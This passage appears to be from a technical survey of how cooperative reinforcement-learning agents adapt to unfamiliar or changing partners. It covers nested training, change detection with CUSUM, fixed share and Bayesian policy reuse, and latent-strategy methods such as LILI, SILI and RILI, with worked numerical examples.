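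The size of the gain also depends on the choice of test partners. The test partners came from the same procedure as the partners in nested training, whereas agents with the original training had never met an adaptive partner. Biswas and colleagues chose training and test partners who cooperated poorly with each other, to make the test harder. But even very similar partners would cooperate poorly if each waited for the other to act.

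The result was similar in a second task, where two agents had to stand beside the same fruit on a grid and pick it up at the same moment. With unseen adaptive partners, the nested agent succeeded in 86% of episodes and the best agent with original training in 58%. Each agent succeeded in 93% to 95% of episodes with fixed partners.

Biswas and colleagues trained pairs of agents that updated at the same time. These agents succeeded in 100% of episodes with their training partners but only 18.75% with others. Some new pairs failed even though both agents had settled on the same salad, so they must have relied on habits formed with their training partners, beyond the choice of recipe. Nested agents did 5 to 28 percentage points worse with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones.

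Differences between the unfamiliar partners may explain part of this contrast. The co-trained agents appear to have been matched with agents from other co-trained pairs, which were just as rigid, while the nested agents were matched with partners that had learned to follow.

### Waiting, leading and probing

Level-1 partners learned to wait for a level-0 chef to commit to a recipe before committing themselves, which they did in 85.5% of episodes, typically five steps later. Level-2 agents learned to lead, committing first in 79.6% of episodes. When they led, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the agent's recipe 84% of the time. Agents with the original training committed first in only 23% to 46% of episodes. They had learned to follow fixed chefs, so when they met another follower, both could end up waiting.

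In a harder version with six salads, each partner could make only two, and the agent did not know which. The level-2 agent learned to probe by picking up an ingredient and holding it while it watched the partner. Partners responded after a median of 12 steps if they could use the ingredient and 29 if they could not.

The agent was better at choosing a suitable ingredient than at recovering from a bad choice. Its first ingredient suited the partner in 87% of episodes. When the first ingredient was unsuitable, the agent switched to a suitable one 61% of the time, and only 21% of those episodes succeeded. Overall, the agent succeeded in 77% of episodes, compared with 28% to 41% for the other architectures. But the others had only the original training in this version, so the comparison does not separate the effect of nesting from that of the architecture.

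GPT-6.1, a large language model from OpenAI, played in the same two settings without any training on the task. It succeeded in 89% of episodes when every partner could make every salad, compared with 82% for NestRL, but in 33% when partners' abilities differed. Its success rate with these differing partners rose from 16% in the first episode of a round to 46% in the fifth, so it did learn about them, but slowly.

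Sriraman and colleagues found similar probing with ConventionPlay, which trains its final agent with a mixture of fixed partners and partners who can adapt to some conventions but not all. When some conventions gave higher rewards than others, their agents scored 10% to 50% higher than other methods when paired with adaptive partners. They scored up to 5% lower with fixed partners, because they spent time testing whether the partner would move to a better convention.

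The results also show that nesting alone is not enough, and that what an agent learns depends on which adaptive partners it trains with. SyKLRBR, an older nested method, uses level-1 partners who adapt to every convention. In a simulated manufacturing task where all conventions gave the same reward, its agents scored about 9% of the maximum with partners who could follow only some conventions, while ConventionPlay and ordinary population training both scored about 83%. When the conventions gave different rewards, ordinary population training fell to 14% and ConventionPlay to 54%.

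### How much does the NestRL theorem prove?

Biswas and colleagues also prove that nested training never produces "signalling conventions". They define such a convention as a joint solution that relies on an arbitrary signal irrelevant to the task and is incompatible with every other joint solution. A joint solution is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. The theorem has three assumptions:

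- The level-0 policies contain no signalling conventions.
- Each new agent finds the policy with the highest average return over at least two lower-level partners, and some single policy forms a joint solution with every one of them.
- The lower-level partners stay frozen.

The proof starts from the second assumption. If one policy can achieve the best possible return with every partner, any policy with the highest average return across partners must do so too. The new agent therefore forms a joint solution with each partner. The partners do not use signalling conventions, and a signalling policy would be incompatible with them, so the new agent does not use one either. The same argument applies at the next level.

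Almost all of this follows from the definition and the second assumption. If a policy forms joint solutions with two different partners, those solutions are compatible with each other, so by definition neither can be a signalling convention. This holds however the agent was trained, even without the method's distinctive features, frozen partners and hand-written level-0 policies. Those features may well help an agent reach such a policy in practice, but the theorem assumes that the agent has already reached it.

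The proof also has a gap. It shows that the agent is a best response to each partner, but a joint solution also requires the partner to be a best response to the agent, and a slow, hand-written chef may not be one.

The second assumption is strong because it requires that an agent lose nothing while finding out who its partner is. In the corridor pool where half the partners always keep left and half always keep right, an agent with memory still has to guess at the first encounter. Over five encounters it averages 4.5 passes, while an agent that knew the partner's side would pass five times, so no single policy is a best response to both kinds of partner. Sriraman and colleagues likewise note that their own agents may earn less with a particular partner than a specialist would.

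The assumption can hold when there is time to spare. A chef who waits five steps to see what the partner is making loses nothing if the salad still arrives by step 40. The assumption is harder to satisfy when partners' abilities differ, because a wrong first ingredient usually led to failure.

The definition also leaves out habits that a whole population shares. All the level-1 partners learned to wait, and the level-2 agent learned to lead them. This division of roles works with every partner in the pool, so it does not count as a signalling convention, yet it could fail with someone who also expects to lead. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may not adapt through this kind of reasoning and that they did not model partners above level 1. They also tested the agent with 25 people, though they had not designed any stage of the training to match how people behave.

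## How does an agent notice that its partner has switched?

An agent that has worked out its partner's strategy can go wrong again when the partner switches to another. One long-standing approach assumes that the world moves among a limited number of stationary regimes. The agent then has to notice that the regime has changed and identify the new one, a task researchers call context detection.

### Hidden modes

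*An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, by Choi, Yeung and Zhang, formalizes this assumption as a hidden-mode Markov decision process. The world has a small number of modes, each an ordinary Markov decision process. It switches between them according to a Markov chain, and the agent never sees which mode is active. In the corridor, one mode could be a partner who keeps left 90% of the time and another a partner who does so 30% of the time, with a 2% chance of a switch at each encounter.

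In such a chain, the next mode depends only on the current one. This suits a partner who switches for reasons of their own, but not one who moves to the right because the agent keeps blocking them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) uses a looser description without the chain, with only a family of decision processes and a series of changepoints where one process replaces another.

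If the agent doesn't know the modes in advance, it has to discover them. da Silva, Basso and colleagues (2006), in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection*, proposed an algorithm for this called RLCD:

1. The agent keeps a separate model for each mode it has found so far. Each model predicts the next state and reward.
2. After every step, the agent scores each model's prediction and blends the result with the model's earlier scores, so that one surprise has little effect.
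3. It acts on the model with the best score, and updates only that model.
4. If even the best score falls below a threshold, the agent opens a new model and starts learning it from scratch.

Like BPR+, RLCD can reuse an old model when a partner returns to an old habit. But it creates new models in response to ordinary noise if its threshold is too strict, and combines two different strategies in one model if the threshold is too lax.

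### The CUSUM test

A statistical test can give the threshold a clearer meaning. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from 1954. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to reinforcement learning. The test compares how well an old and a new model explain each observation:

L = ln(probability under the new model / probability under the old model)

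W becomes max(0, W + L)

W starts at zero, and the agent declares a change as soon as W exceeds a threshold h. Before a change, L is negative on average, so W stays near zero. After a change, L is positive on average, so W rises. Because W can't fall below zero, evidence for the old behaviour doesn't accumulate, and the agent takes no longer to detect a switch by a partner who has kept left for a year than by one who has kept left for a week.

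Suppose the corridor partner switches from stepping left 90% of the time to stepping left 30% of the time. A left step gives L = ln(0.3/0.9) ≈ −1.1, and a right step gives L = ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.9. To keep false alarms to at most one per 1,000 encounters on average, the designer sets h = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. Four right steps in a row add up to 7.8 and set off the alarm.

When false alarms are rare, the average delay in the worst case is approximately

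delay ≈ h / D

where D is the average value of L after the change. Here D is about 1.03, so the delay is about seven encounters. If the partner had only gone from 90% left to 80%, D would be 0.044 and the delay about 156 encounters. Small changes take much longer to detect, and extra caution costs more too. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds two encounters to the delay in the first case and 52 in the second.

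The basic test works only if both the old and the new behaviour are known. Alegre and colleagues combine a version of it with learned models, so that their agent builds a library of contexts, each with its own policy, and reuses a policy when its context returns. Their contexts are things like wind or a robot malfunction, which may have nothing in common. Their method does not take into account that one person's successive strategies may be related.

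### Bayesian policy reuse

If the designer can list the likely strategies beforehand, the agent doesn't need to learn new models during the task. Bayesian policy reuse prepares a response to each strategy and then chooses among the responses:

1. Before the task, the designer collects a set of partner strategies and trains a set of policies for the agent.
2. The designer tries every policy with every strategy and records the spread of returns. This gives the performance model P(U | m, π), the probability of return U when the partner follows strategy m and the agent follows policy π.
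3. During the task, the agent keeps a belief β(m), the probability that its partner is using strategy m. It usually starts with equal probabilities.
4. The agent calculates which single policy has the highest expected return under this belief. It then plays the policy that is most likely to beat that figure, which need not be the same one.
5. It observes a signal σ, such as the return or the partner's moves, multiplies β(m) by P(σ | m, π), and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Then it returns to step 4.

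The last step updates the agent's belief using Bayes' rule, which works well as long as the partner keeps to one strategy. Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019) point out in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents* that after a switch, the belief often takes many steps to reflect the change because it still includes all the evidence from the start.

### Fixed share

*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) introduced fixed share, which reduces this lag with one extra step. The agent gives each of N strategies a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and updates them in two steps after each observation.

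First it updates the weights by prediction loss. The loss ℓᵢ of strategy i is −ln of the probability that the strategy gave to what the partner actually did:

vᵢ = wᵢ exp(−ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ exp(−ℓⱼ)

With this loss, the formula is the same as Bayes' rule. Then each strategy gives up a fraction α of its weight, which the others share equally:

wᵢ becomes (1 − α) vᵢ + α (1 − vᵢ)/(N − 1)

Even a strategy that has predicted badly so far now keeps a weight of at least roughly α/(N − 1), so its weight can recover quickly if the partner adopts that strategy.

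Suppose there are two strategies and α = 0.02. The partner makes a certain move 80% of the time under one strategy and 20% under the other, so a typical observation favours the strategy in use by 4 to 1. The agent makes 100 observations that favour the first strategy, and then the partner switches to the second.

| Observations since the switch | Weight of the second strategy, fixed share | Weight of the second strategy, ordinary Bayes |
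|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | About 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| 1 | 11% | Still about 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| 2 | 35% | About 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 3 | 67% | About 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| 100 | 97% | 50% |

Fixed share starts to favor the new partner at the third observation after the switch. Ordinary Bayesian weighting needs 100 observations just to return to even odds, because it has built up odds of 4¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of the old partner.

However, fixed share never reaches full confidence and is easier to mislead. Three uncharacteristic moves in a row from a steady partner also reverse its estimate, and with these probabilities such a run occurs about once every 155 observations. A smaller α makes these mistakes rarer but slows the response to a real switch.

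Fixed share is also exactly Bayes' rule for a hidden-mode model in which the partner switches strategy with probability α after each observation and is equally likely to move to any other strategy. Setting α = 0.02 therefore means expecting a switch about every 50 observations. The decaying beliefs that Mirsky and colleagues describe work similarly. The later method TALENTS applies fixed share to clusters of latent strategies.

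### What the tracking bound covers

Tracking regret compares the agent's total prediction loss with that of the best sequence of listed strategies, where the sequence may switch k times. Over T observations, fixed share guarantees

tracking regret ≤ ln N + k ln((N − 1)/α) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α))

The three terms are the regret from not knowing the partner's first strategy, from not knowing when the partner switches and to which strategy, and from allowing for switches that never happen. In the example, with one switch in 200 observations, the bound is 0.7 + 3.9 + 4.0 = 8.6. Ordinary Bayesian weighting has a tracking regret of 100 ln 4, or about 139.

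The bound limits prediction loss, not lost team reward. A small prediction error can greatly reduce the reward if it puts the agent on the wrong side of the corridor, while a large error may not reduce it at all if the best response is the same. Like external regret, the bound also takes the partner's moves as given. It compares the agent only with the listed strategies, so if none of them resembles the partner, the agent can meet the bound and still predict badly.

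### Teammates who switch

Ravula and colleagues studied switching in a grid game where two predators must catch the same prey. The teammate's type is the prey it is chasing, and it may change its target during the game. A teammate chasing one prey moves up in some places and left in others, so the distribution of its moves changes with its position even when its type stays the same. This violates the assumption behind a standard change test that observations between changes come from one fixed distribution.

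Ravula and colleagues recorded how probable each of the partner's moves was under each partner type. They arranged these probabilities as an image, with a row for each type and a column for each time step. When the partner switches type, the bright line of high probabilities jumps to another row. They trained an image-recognition network to find these jumps, and the agent discards its evidence from before the jump.

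The network was more accurate with a longer history. It classified 88% of cases correctly with a window of 20 steps, 72% with 16, 53% with 14 and 22% with 10. It looks for the change in the middle of the window, so even the best version recognises a switch about ten steps late. With windows of 14 or 10 steps, the team took longer to catch the prey than with an agent that ignored the possibility of switching. A standard Bayesian change detector did worst of all. A poor detector could be worse than none even when the teammate never switched.

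*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors using two robot arms in a shared workspace. One arm followed a script and switched once from one of four behaviours, such as helping or blocking, to another. The best detector that received no privileged information, the paper's own UA-ToM, caught 86% of switches within three steps, while the worst caught 30%. After the switch, the arms came dangerously close an average of 1.1 times with some kind of detector and 2.3 times without one.

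But this benefit disappeared in a second test with longer runs.

| Method, longer runs | Switches detected | Collisions after the switch | Steps at close range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told about the switch | 100% | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| UA-ToM | 97.5% | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Mamba, a general sequence model | 98.5% | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| LIAM, which models the partner | 97.3% | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| No detection | 0% | 2.4 | 5.0 |

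Even a robot that knew exactly when the switch happened did no better than one that never detected it. Naik and colleagues conclude that the detection rate alone does not determine safety, and suggest that an abrupt change of plan can bring the arms too close together. Detecting a switch helps only if the agent has a better response and can move to it smoothly.

### Subtasks, goals and abilities

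A regime can be a cluster of policies rather than a complete strategy for the task. Fastap, from *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change* (2023), trains many simulated teammates and clusters their policies, adding a new cluster when a policy fits no existing one. It then trains the agent with teammates that change policy mid-episode, and the agent learns to infer a teammate's current cluster from its own observations.

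CBPR uses smaller units with recognisable names. In *Beyond Single Stationary Policies* (2024), Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that people's behaviour in Overcooked varies widely but that they do much the same jobs. Their "meta-tasks" include putting onions in the pot and delivering soup, plus a category called "others". The agent has one policy for each meta-task and chooses among them by Bayesian policy reuse.

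Ordinary policy reuse often updates its belief about what the partner is doing only after a game, from the score. CBPR also updates it at every step, from the person's last 20 actions. When the person starts a new job, most of those actions still come from the old one, so if all actions are equally informative, they favour the new job only after more than ten steps. In one game, a person picked up a soup that the agent was about to serve. The CBPR agent put down its plate and fetched onions, while an agent trained with a fixed model of human play kept holding its plate.

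Wang and colleagues tested CBPR with scripted partners who switched jobs between games, or every 100 or 200 steps within a game. It outscored the other agents in most cases. In tests with 25 people, CBPR scored significantly higher in nine of twelve comparisons across four kitchens. These scores don't measure how often people switched or how quickly the agent adapted. Wang and colleagues also prove that CBPR settles on the best response in its library, but the proof assumes that the person stays with one meta-task until the agent has settled.

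The agent didn't need a detailed list of jobs, but with unskilled partners it did need the "others" category, which covers a partner doing none of the listed jobs and models that partner as acting at random. In one kitchen, an agent with three meta-tasks and this category averaged a reward of 669 with low-skilled partners, compared with 40 without the category. With highly skilled partners, removing the category made little difference (648 against 623).

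A person can also change the goal itself. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps a person cook one of 30 recipes and has to notice when they switch to another. The robot keeps several candidate subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to one recipe. When a new action rules them all out, it infers a switch. For example, if someone making a salad picks up chocolate, the robot infers a switch because no salad recipe explains that action.

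The robot then has to decide which past actions still matter. A complete reset, as in the grid game, would discard useful information, because chopped fruit can go into a parfait as well as a smoothie. The robot keeps the actions that are common to many recipes and drops the more specific ones first. It also does the widely useful jobs itself, leaving the person the steps that reveal more about their goal.

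In simulations of all 870 ordered pairs of recipes, this robot settled on the correct new goal sooner than a recursive Bayesian filter, which allows for goal changes in much the same way as fixed share. The advantage remained when the simulated person made a mistake in 10% of steps. But the filter used only a short history and wasn't paired with actions meant to draw information from the person, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the detection method. The test on a real robot was a single demonstration with one of the researchers. The method assumes that the robot and the person take turns and never repeat an action, and it can't detect a switch while the person's actions still fit the old recipe.

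Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, track what a partner can do instead of what they want. In their version of Overcooked, ten yes-or-no abilities, such as chopping and handling a particular plate, give 1,024 possible partners. The agent samples combinations of abilities, plans how a team with those abilities would do the task, and keeps the combinations whose plans resemble what happened.

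In one test, a simulated partner couldn't chop or deliver for the first five tasks, then changed to one who couldn't handle plates or deliver. The agent revised its estimate until it was wrong about only one ability in ten. It has no separate change detector and pools the combinations of abilities it has accepted across tasks, so new evidence has to outweigh the old. It would probably take longer to notice a switch after 50 tasks than one after five.

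The original method was less accurate with people. In recordings of 15 people whose abilities the researchers had restricted, it got between 46% and 75% of abilities wrong, depending on the restrictions. People often chose a different plan from the one the agent expected. Comparing their behaviour with many possible plans instead of one reduced the error to between 27% and 39%. Nobody's abilities changed without the agent's knowledge during the recordings, so the study doesn't show how well the method would detect such a change in a person.

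### Delay and false alarms

All these methods rely on observing what the partner does. An agent that sees only its rewards has much less information. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests how well rewards alone reveal a change. Its two agents learn a simple code, in which a speaker names a colour and a listener walks to the matching landmark. After 20,000 episodes of 25 steps each, the researchers change either the landmarks' colours or the rule for which landmark earns the reward.

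The PPR detector averages the team's return over eight episodes, measures how sharply this average moves, and tests whether recent movements differ from earlier ones. A simpler detector, used for comparison, tests the averages directly. The figures are means over three training runs.

| Detector | What changed | Delay in episodes | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | Reward rule | 251 | 11 |
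| PPR | Colours | 262 | 8 |
| Averages only | Reward rule | 104 | 298 |
| Averages only | Colours | 52 | 300 |

The simpler detector has a shorter delay, but it raised 300 alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67. Random alarms at that rate would also flag the change after about 67 episodes, so these alarms carry very little information. PPR raises an alarm only about once every 2,000 episodes, so an alarm 250 episodes after the change is a real detection. Testing the raw returns produced almost no false alarms but missed the change in two of three runs for each type of change.

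A delay of 250 episodes may be acceptable in training, but it is too long with a person. Li and colleagues' participants played 15 one-minute games with their agent, and 250 would take more than four hours. Even 50 games is more than most experiments ask for. The comparison is rough, because the 250-episode delay was measured in agents that were still learning, and after a change of task instead of partner. But an agent that has to notice a switch during a game will almost certainly need to watch its partner's actions. The CUSUM example took about seven observed steps, and Naik and colleagues' better detectors typically took two.

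### Why slow drift can go unnoticed

A detector built for sudden changes can miss a partner who changes just as much gradually. PPR squares each change in the average return, so small changes count for very little. If the return drops by 10 points at once, the eight-episode average falls by 1.25 per episode for eight episodes, and each squared change is about 1.6. If the return drops by the same 10 points over 100 episodes, the average falls by about 0.1 per episode, and each squared change is about 0.01.

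Comparing recent behaviour with slightly older behaviour can also miss a gradual change. Suppose an agent compares each block of 20 corridor encounters with the block before, and declares a switch if the partner's share of left steps differs by more than 0.25. If the partner's chance of stepping left falls by 0.01 at every encounter, their expected share of left steps falls by only 0.2 from one block to the next. They can go from stepping left 90% of the time to 10% without the agent declaring a switch, unless random variation pushes a difference above 0.25. Comparing every block with the first would detect this change, but the agent would also keep declaring a switch because of a harmless change it had already dealt with.

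When a partner drifts, an RLCD agent may never open a new model because it keeps updating the active one. It can follow the drift this way, but it overwrites what it had learned about the partner's old habit and has to learn it again if the partner goes back to it.

Drift also causes trouble for an agent with a fixed list of strategies, because a drifting partner may match none of them for a while. Suppose the list contains only "90% left" and "30% left", and the partner now goes left 60% of the time. The evidence slightly favours "30% left", so an agent using Bayes' rule eventually moves to the right. It then passes 40% of the time, but would have passed 60% of the time if it had stayed on the left.

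## How can an agent track a strategy it never observes?

An agent can describe its partner's strategy with numbers instead of choosing from a fixed list. It can then describe a partner who keeps left 60% of the time as somewhere between partners who do so 90% and 30% of the time. The agent has to infer the numbers in its description from its own experience, because nobody tells it the partner's strategy or what each number should mean.

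### Hidden parameters

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, developed the underlying model for physical tasks. An agent that swings bats will meet bats of many weights and lengths. Learning each one from nothing would be wasteful, since a few numbers account for most of the difference between them. A hidden-parameter Markov decision process describes the whole family of tasks at once:

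T(s′ | s, a, θ), with θ drawn from P_Θ

The hidden parameter θ represents the properties of one bat, and P_Θ gives the probability of each value of θ. If the agent knew θ, it would face an ordinary Markov decision process. It can use earlier bats to learn how θ affects a swing, so with a new bat it only has to estimate θ, which may take a few swings.

With a partner, the latent strategy z replaces θ. In the corridor, z could be a single number, the partner's chance of keeping left. The partner's strategy can also affect rewards, which Doshi-Velez and Konidaris kept the same for every bat.

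They assume that θ stays fixed throughout a task and that the agent knows when it has picked up a new bat. Neither assumption fits people well, because a person can change strategy without notice, partly in response to the agent. The methods LILI, SILI and RILI keep the strategy fixed within each interaction but let it change unannounced between interactions. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* adds a rule by which the hidden parameter can change during an episode.

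### Learning numbers without labels

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a record into a few numbers, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the record from them. A few numbers usually can't hold the whole record, so training favours the information that helps reconstruction most. For example, if an encoder has to summarise 50 corridor encounters in one number, the fraction in which the partner stepped left is a good choice.

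In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number, and the decoder receives a random draw:

z = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution

Because the randomness is all in ε, training can still work out how a change in μ or σ would affect the reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal. For one number it is

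KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every record, but then z contains no information about the record. Narrowing σ to 0.1 raises the penalty to at least 1.8. Training therefore narrows σ only where the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the added penalty, so a large σ can indicate uncertainty. Drawing z at random also tends to give nearby values of z similar meanings.

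### LILI: predicting the next strategy

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, applied the encoder–decoder idea to partners who change between interactions. Their method is LILI, one of the architectures that Biswas and colleagues later tested with nested training. Its encoder E compresses the last interaction into a prediction of the partner's next strategy, z(i) = E(τ(i−1)). Training maximises

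Σᵢ Σₜ log P(next state, reward | state, action, z(i))

where the states, actions and rewards all come from interaction i. The encoder receives one interaction and the decoder has to account for the next one. A z that described only what the partner did last time would therefore do badly whenever the partner reacts to the agent. LILI's encoder gives a single value for each of eight numbers, without a σ.

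The agent's policy π(a | s, z) takes the partner's predicted strategy z as an input. Xie and colleagues train it to maximise reward over all future interactions. Since the agent's behaviour in one interaction affects the partner's strategy in the next, this objective encourages the agent to steer that strategy without a separate reward for doing so.

In one simulation, the agent chases a hidden target on a circle. The target moves 0.2 radians clockwise if the agent finishes an interaction inside the circle, and counterclockwise by the same amount if it finishes outside. A version of LILI that maximised only the current interaction's reward followed the target accurately wherever it went. Full LILI deliberately stopped short of the target or overshot it, which kept the target close to the agent's starting point and shortened every later chase.

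Xie and colleagues also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker aimed away from where LILI's robot had last blocked. In the last 100 shots of training, LILI blocked 91%, compared with 44% for the same learning algorithm without a latent strategy, which had specialised in one half of the table. When blocks on the left earned a bonus, LILI got the striker to aim left 41% of the time. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so it could have aimed left at most about half the time.

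The version that did not plan to influence its opponent also played against one human expert, and blocked 29 of 40 shots. Xie and colleagues had intended to test LILI with more people, but found its policy too brittle. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, and these blocks often failed when a person's shot was slightly off.

### SILI: rewarding a steady partner

A partner whose strategy keeps changing is hard to learn from. SILI, the method of Wang and colleagues in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, adds a reward for keeping the strategy the same:

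R_total = (1 − β) R_task − β d(z(i), z(i−1))

Here d is the distance between two successive predicted strategies, and β sets the weight given to stability. The paper's example is a pair of volleyball players who both hesitate when the ball lands between them. One can step back clearly and consistently, so that the other learns to go for the ball.

With continuous strategies, d is the ordinary distance between two points. Wang and colleagues found that this often made the reward noisy, because small prediction errors looked like changes in the partner. In most of their tests, they therefore sorted strategies into categories and set d to 1 if the category changed and 0 otherwise.

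Keeping a partner's strategy stable can take time to improve an agent's reward. In one test, a speaker kept its code for naming landmarks only if the listener made a detour to visit the speaker. SILI learned to make the detour after about 250 interactions. LILI discovered it after about 1,250 but soon stopped making it, because the detour lowered its task reward at first.

The extra reward can also lead the agent to accept a lower task reward. Suppose an agent could earn a task reward of 1 per interaction by following a partner who changes category every time, or 0.8 by getting the partner to stay in one category. Its total reward is 1 − 2β in the first case and 0.8(1 − β) in the second, so it prefers the steady partner whenever β exceeds 1/6. Wang and colleagues note that stabilising should not reduce the task reward in the long run if some stable strategy is at least as good for the agent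 as every other. They add that some partners can't be stabilised.

### When one reaction rule is not enough

LILI and SILI both assume that every partner reacts by the same rule. Suppose the tower-building robot from Parekh and Losey's example has just picked an orange block. One person copies the robot and will choose orange next, while another avoids the robot's last choice. LILI's encoder uses only the last interaction, which may be identical for both people. If it is, the encoder has to make the same prediction for both, which is at best a compromise that fits neither.

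RILI, short for Robustly Influencing Latent Intent, looks further back to find out which rule the partner is following. Parekh and Losey build it from four networks and a policy:

- The strategy encoder E_z turns the record of one interaction into a strategy, z(i) = E_z(τ(i)).
- The dynamics encoder E_p turns the last m strategies into a description of the partner's reaction rule, p = E_p(z(i), …, z(i−m+1)). Parekh and Losey use m = 4.
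- The predictor φ combines the two into the next strategy, z(i+1) = φ(p, z(i), τ(i)).
- The decoder D takes a strategy and the robot's trajectory ξ (its states and actions, without rewards) and estimates the reward at each time step.

In the two-level model, p only identified the person. Here, p and z are both vectors of ten numbers that the robot has to infer. The dynamics encoder and the predictor are variational, so each also gives a standard deviation.

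The first loss asks whether a strategy explains the interaction it came from:

L_z = ‖ r(i) − D(ξ(i), z(i)) ‖

The symbol r(i) is the list of rewards in interaction i, and ‖·‖ measures the size of the difference between two lists. The second loss asks whether the predicted strategy explains the interaction after it:

L_φ = ‖ r(i+1) − D(ξ(i+1), φ(p, z(i), τ(i))) ‖

The second loss also discourages the strategy encoder from copying rewards into z. An interaction in the experiments has ten time steps and z has ten numbers, so the encoder could make L_z zero by copying the ten rewards. The predictor has to produce z(i+1) before the robot moves, when there are no rewards to copy. The same decoder has to work with z from both the encoder and the predictor, which favours a z that describes the partner.

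The total loss is the sum of these two losses and the KL penalty for z and p over sequences of interactions from the robot's memory. The robot keeps minimising this loss as it works.

The policy π(a | s, z, p, σ) takes the predicted strategy, the reaction rule and the uncertainty as inputs. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise reward over all future interactions, as in LILI.

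### One round of tower building

Suppose five blocks lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. At each time step, the robot's reward is minus the distance from its hand to the block the person has chosen. The robot never observes which block that is. In each round, this person chooses the block the robot took in the previous round. The choices so far are as follows.

| Round | Robot's block | Person's block |
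|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |

Before round 5, the trained robot does the following:

1. It looks back at round 4, in which its hand moved from block 3 to block 5 and its rewards fell from 0 to −1 to −2. Only a person at block 3 would produce these rewards. The strategy encoder turns this record into z(4).
2. The dynamics encoder takes z(1) to z(4). The person's choices alone (1, 2, 4, 3) look random. They make sense only beside the robot's choices, so each z has to carry information about the robot as well. Parekh and Losey leave the full records out of this step because each z already summarises one.
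3. The predictor combines "copies the robot" with "the robot took block 5" and predicts block 5, with a small σ.
4. The policy reaches for block 5. If σ were large, block 3 would be safer, because it is never more than two places from the person's block.
5. The robot compares the rewards of round 5 with the decoder's estimates and updates the networks.

Suppose the robot also gets a bonus when the person chooses block 5, the easiest block for the robot to reach. If the person copies the robot, the robot can choose block 5 every time, and the person will keep choosing it too. If the person always takes the block farthest from the robot's last choice, the robot can alternate between blocks 1 and 5. It then matches the person every round and collects the bonus every second round. If the person ignores the robot, the robot can only predict their choices.

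### Changing, returning and unfamiliar partners

Parekh and Losey first tested RILI with simulated partners in a chase around a circle, a driving task and a reaching task. Each partner had four or five possible reaction rules and a 1% chance of switching rules after each interaction. RILI performed almost as well as an "oracle" that knew the partner's true strategy. LILI and SILI did little better than an agent with no model of the partner.

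The difference was larger in a version of the circle task where each new partner moved round the circle by its own fixed step of up to half a turn in either direction. The agent met about 300 partners over 30,000 interactions. RILI again came close to the oracle's performance, while LILI and SILI matched the agent with no model, which had learned to wait near the centre of the circle.

To test memory, Parekh and Losey then stopped all learning and brought back the first five partners for 1,000 interactions each. RILI still performed close to the oracle. But these partners followed the same kind of rule as the other 300 and differed only in step size. A robot that had forgotten all five but learned the general pattern would also have done well, so the test does not separate memory from generalisation.

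To create partners outside the training range, the researchers asked people online how they would evade the agent and grouped the answers into four new rules. One was to jump to the point opposite the agent's last position. These partners reacted to the agent, whereas the training partners had moved by fixed steps whatever it did. Every method did worse at first. Over the next 1,000 interactions, more than a person would usually give a robot, RILI recovered towards the oracle's performance, while LILI and SILI recovered only to the level of the agent with no model.

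RILI also needs the partner to follow one rule for a while. Its window of four strategies covers three moves from one strategy to the next, and it has to predict the fourth move. If the partner changes its rule with probability q after each interaction, all four moves follow the same rule with probability (1 − q)³.

| Chance of a new rule after each interaction | Chance that one rule covers all four moves |
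|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 20% | 51% |

The simulations fit this calculation. RILI stayed close to the oracle at 1% and 5% and did clearly worse at 20%, though it still beat the other methods. It also fell short of the oracle after 50,000 interactions in a harder reaching task, where the partner chose three of eight goals in a particular order.

An earlier version by Parekh and colleagues shortens adaptation to a new partner by freezing the policy and retraining only the encoder and decoder. The robot then picks whichever of 10 to 80 previously used trajectories the decoder predicts will earn the highest reward. This worked quickly in simulation, but it can fail if the new partner requires behaviour the robot has never learned.

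### A bound on performance with new partners

Parekh and Losey use PAC-Bayes theory to estimate how well RILI will do with partners it has not met. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The theory bounds a learner's average error on new cases, using its error on past cases and a measure of how closely it has fitted them. Let C_S be the robot's average cost with the N reaction rules it has met, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and C_P its average cost over the whole population of rules. With probability at least 1 − δ,

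C_P ≤ C_S + √[ (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ]

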